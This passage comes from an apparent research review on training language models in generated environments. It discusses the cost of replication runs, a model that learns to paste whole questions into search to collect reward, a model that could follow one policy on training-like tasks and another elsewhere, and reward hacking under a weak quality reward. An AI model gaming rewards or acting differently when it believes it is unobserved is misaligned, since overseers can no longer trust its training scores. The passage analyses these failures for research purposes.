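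A threshold like the one Nguyen and Reddy found in small transformers would show up as a split in outcomes between repeated runs. Testing for this in language models would take perhaps ten collection sizes, with several random collections of each size and several runs on each collection. Even five collections per size and five runs per collection would make 250 training runs. A single run by Zeng and colleagues took 350 to 1,500 GPU-hours, so the experiment would take at least 87,500 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as were used to originally train the model they started from.

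### Shortcuts and goals

Nearly all of these studies report only success rates, so a lower score in a new environment could mean either that the model has lost its skill or that it is pursuing a proxy goal. The BabyAI agent's failure in WebShop looks like lost skill, because the agent often could not produce a valid action.

Kabra and colleagues found a failure closer to learning a proxy. They trained models on different types of question from their fictional worlds. Some required following a chain of relationships, and others added constraints, such as a person's job or hobby. The constraints made the questions look harder, but training on them worsened results on real benchmarks. A rare attribute often identified the right article by itself, so the model learned to paste the whole question into the search box and read the answer from the first result. This earned the reward without breaking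 the question into steps, which real questions usually require. The model had learned a poor strategy rather than a different goal, but the cause resembles that of the CoinRun failure. More constraint questions from the same generator would have reinforced the habit. Questions that follow a chain of relationships act as distinguishing levels, because a single search doesn't answer them.

The calculation for moved coins also applies to environments. Suppose two models are equally good at puzzles, but one does whatever produces an answer that passes the check, while the other also respects limits the user sets, such as leaving certain files alone. Four hundred puzzle generators would give both models the same reward if those limits never conflicted with reaching a correct answer. New environments help only if they raise the share of tasks that contain such a conflict and the checking program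 detects the violation.

A language model can often recognize the kind of task it faces from the wording, which gives it an extra way to behave differently outside training. It could follow one policy on anything that looks like a training puzzle and another policy elsewhere, and its training score would be the same as if it followed the first policy everywhere. A wider range of training environments leaves fewer kinds of task uncovered, but a high score on held-out puzzles from the same collection can't show what the model does on the kinds that remain.

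A reward can also favor the wrong behavior in every environment, and adding environments with the same reward would not fix this. Li and colleagues compared their quality-based reward with one that scored all valid solutions equally. Models trained with the simpler reward on the same ten tasks produced valid answers 87% of the time, but their solutions reached only 18% of the quality of a good conventional algorithm, counting invalid answers as zero. With the quality-based reward, the figures were 93% and 47%. The researchers call the first result reward hacking, since finding some valid solution is fairly easy and the reward gave no extra credit for a better one.
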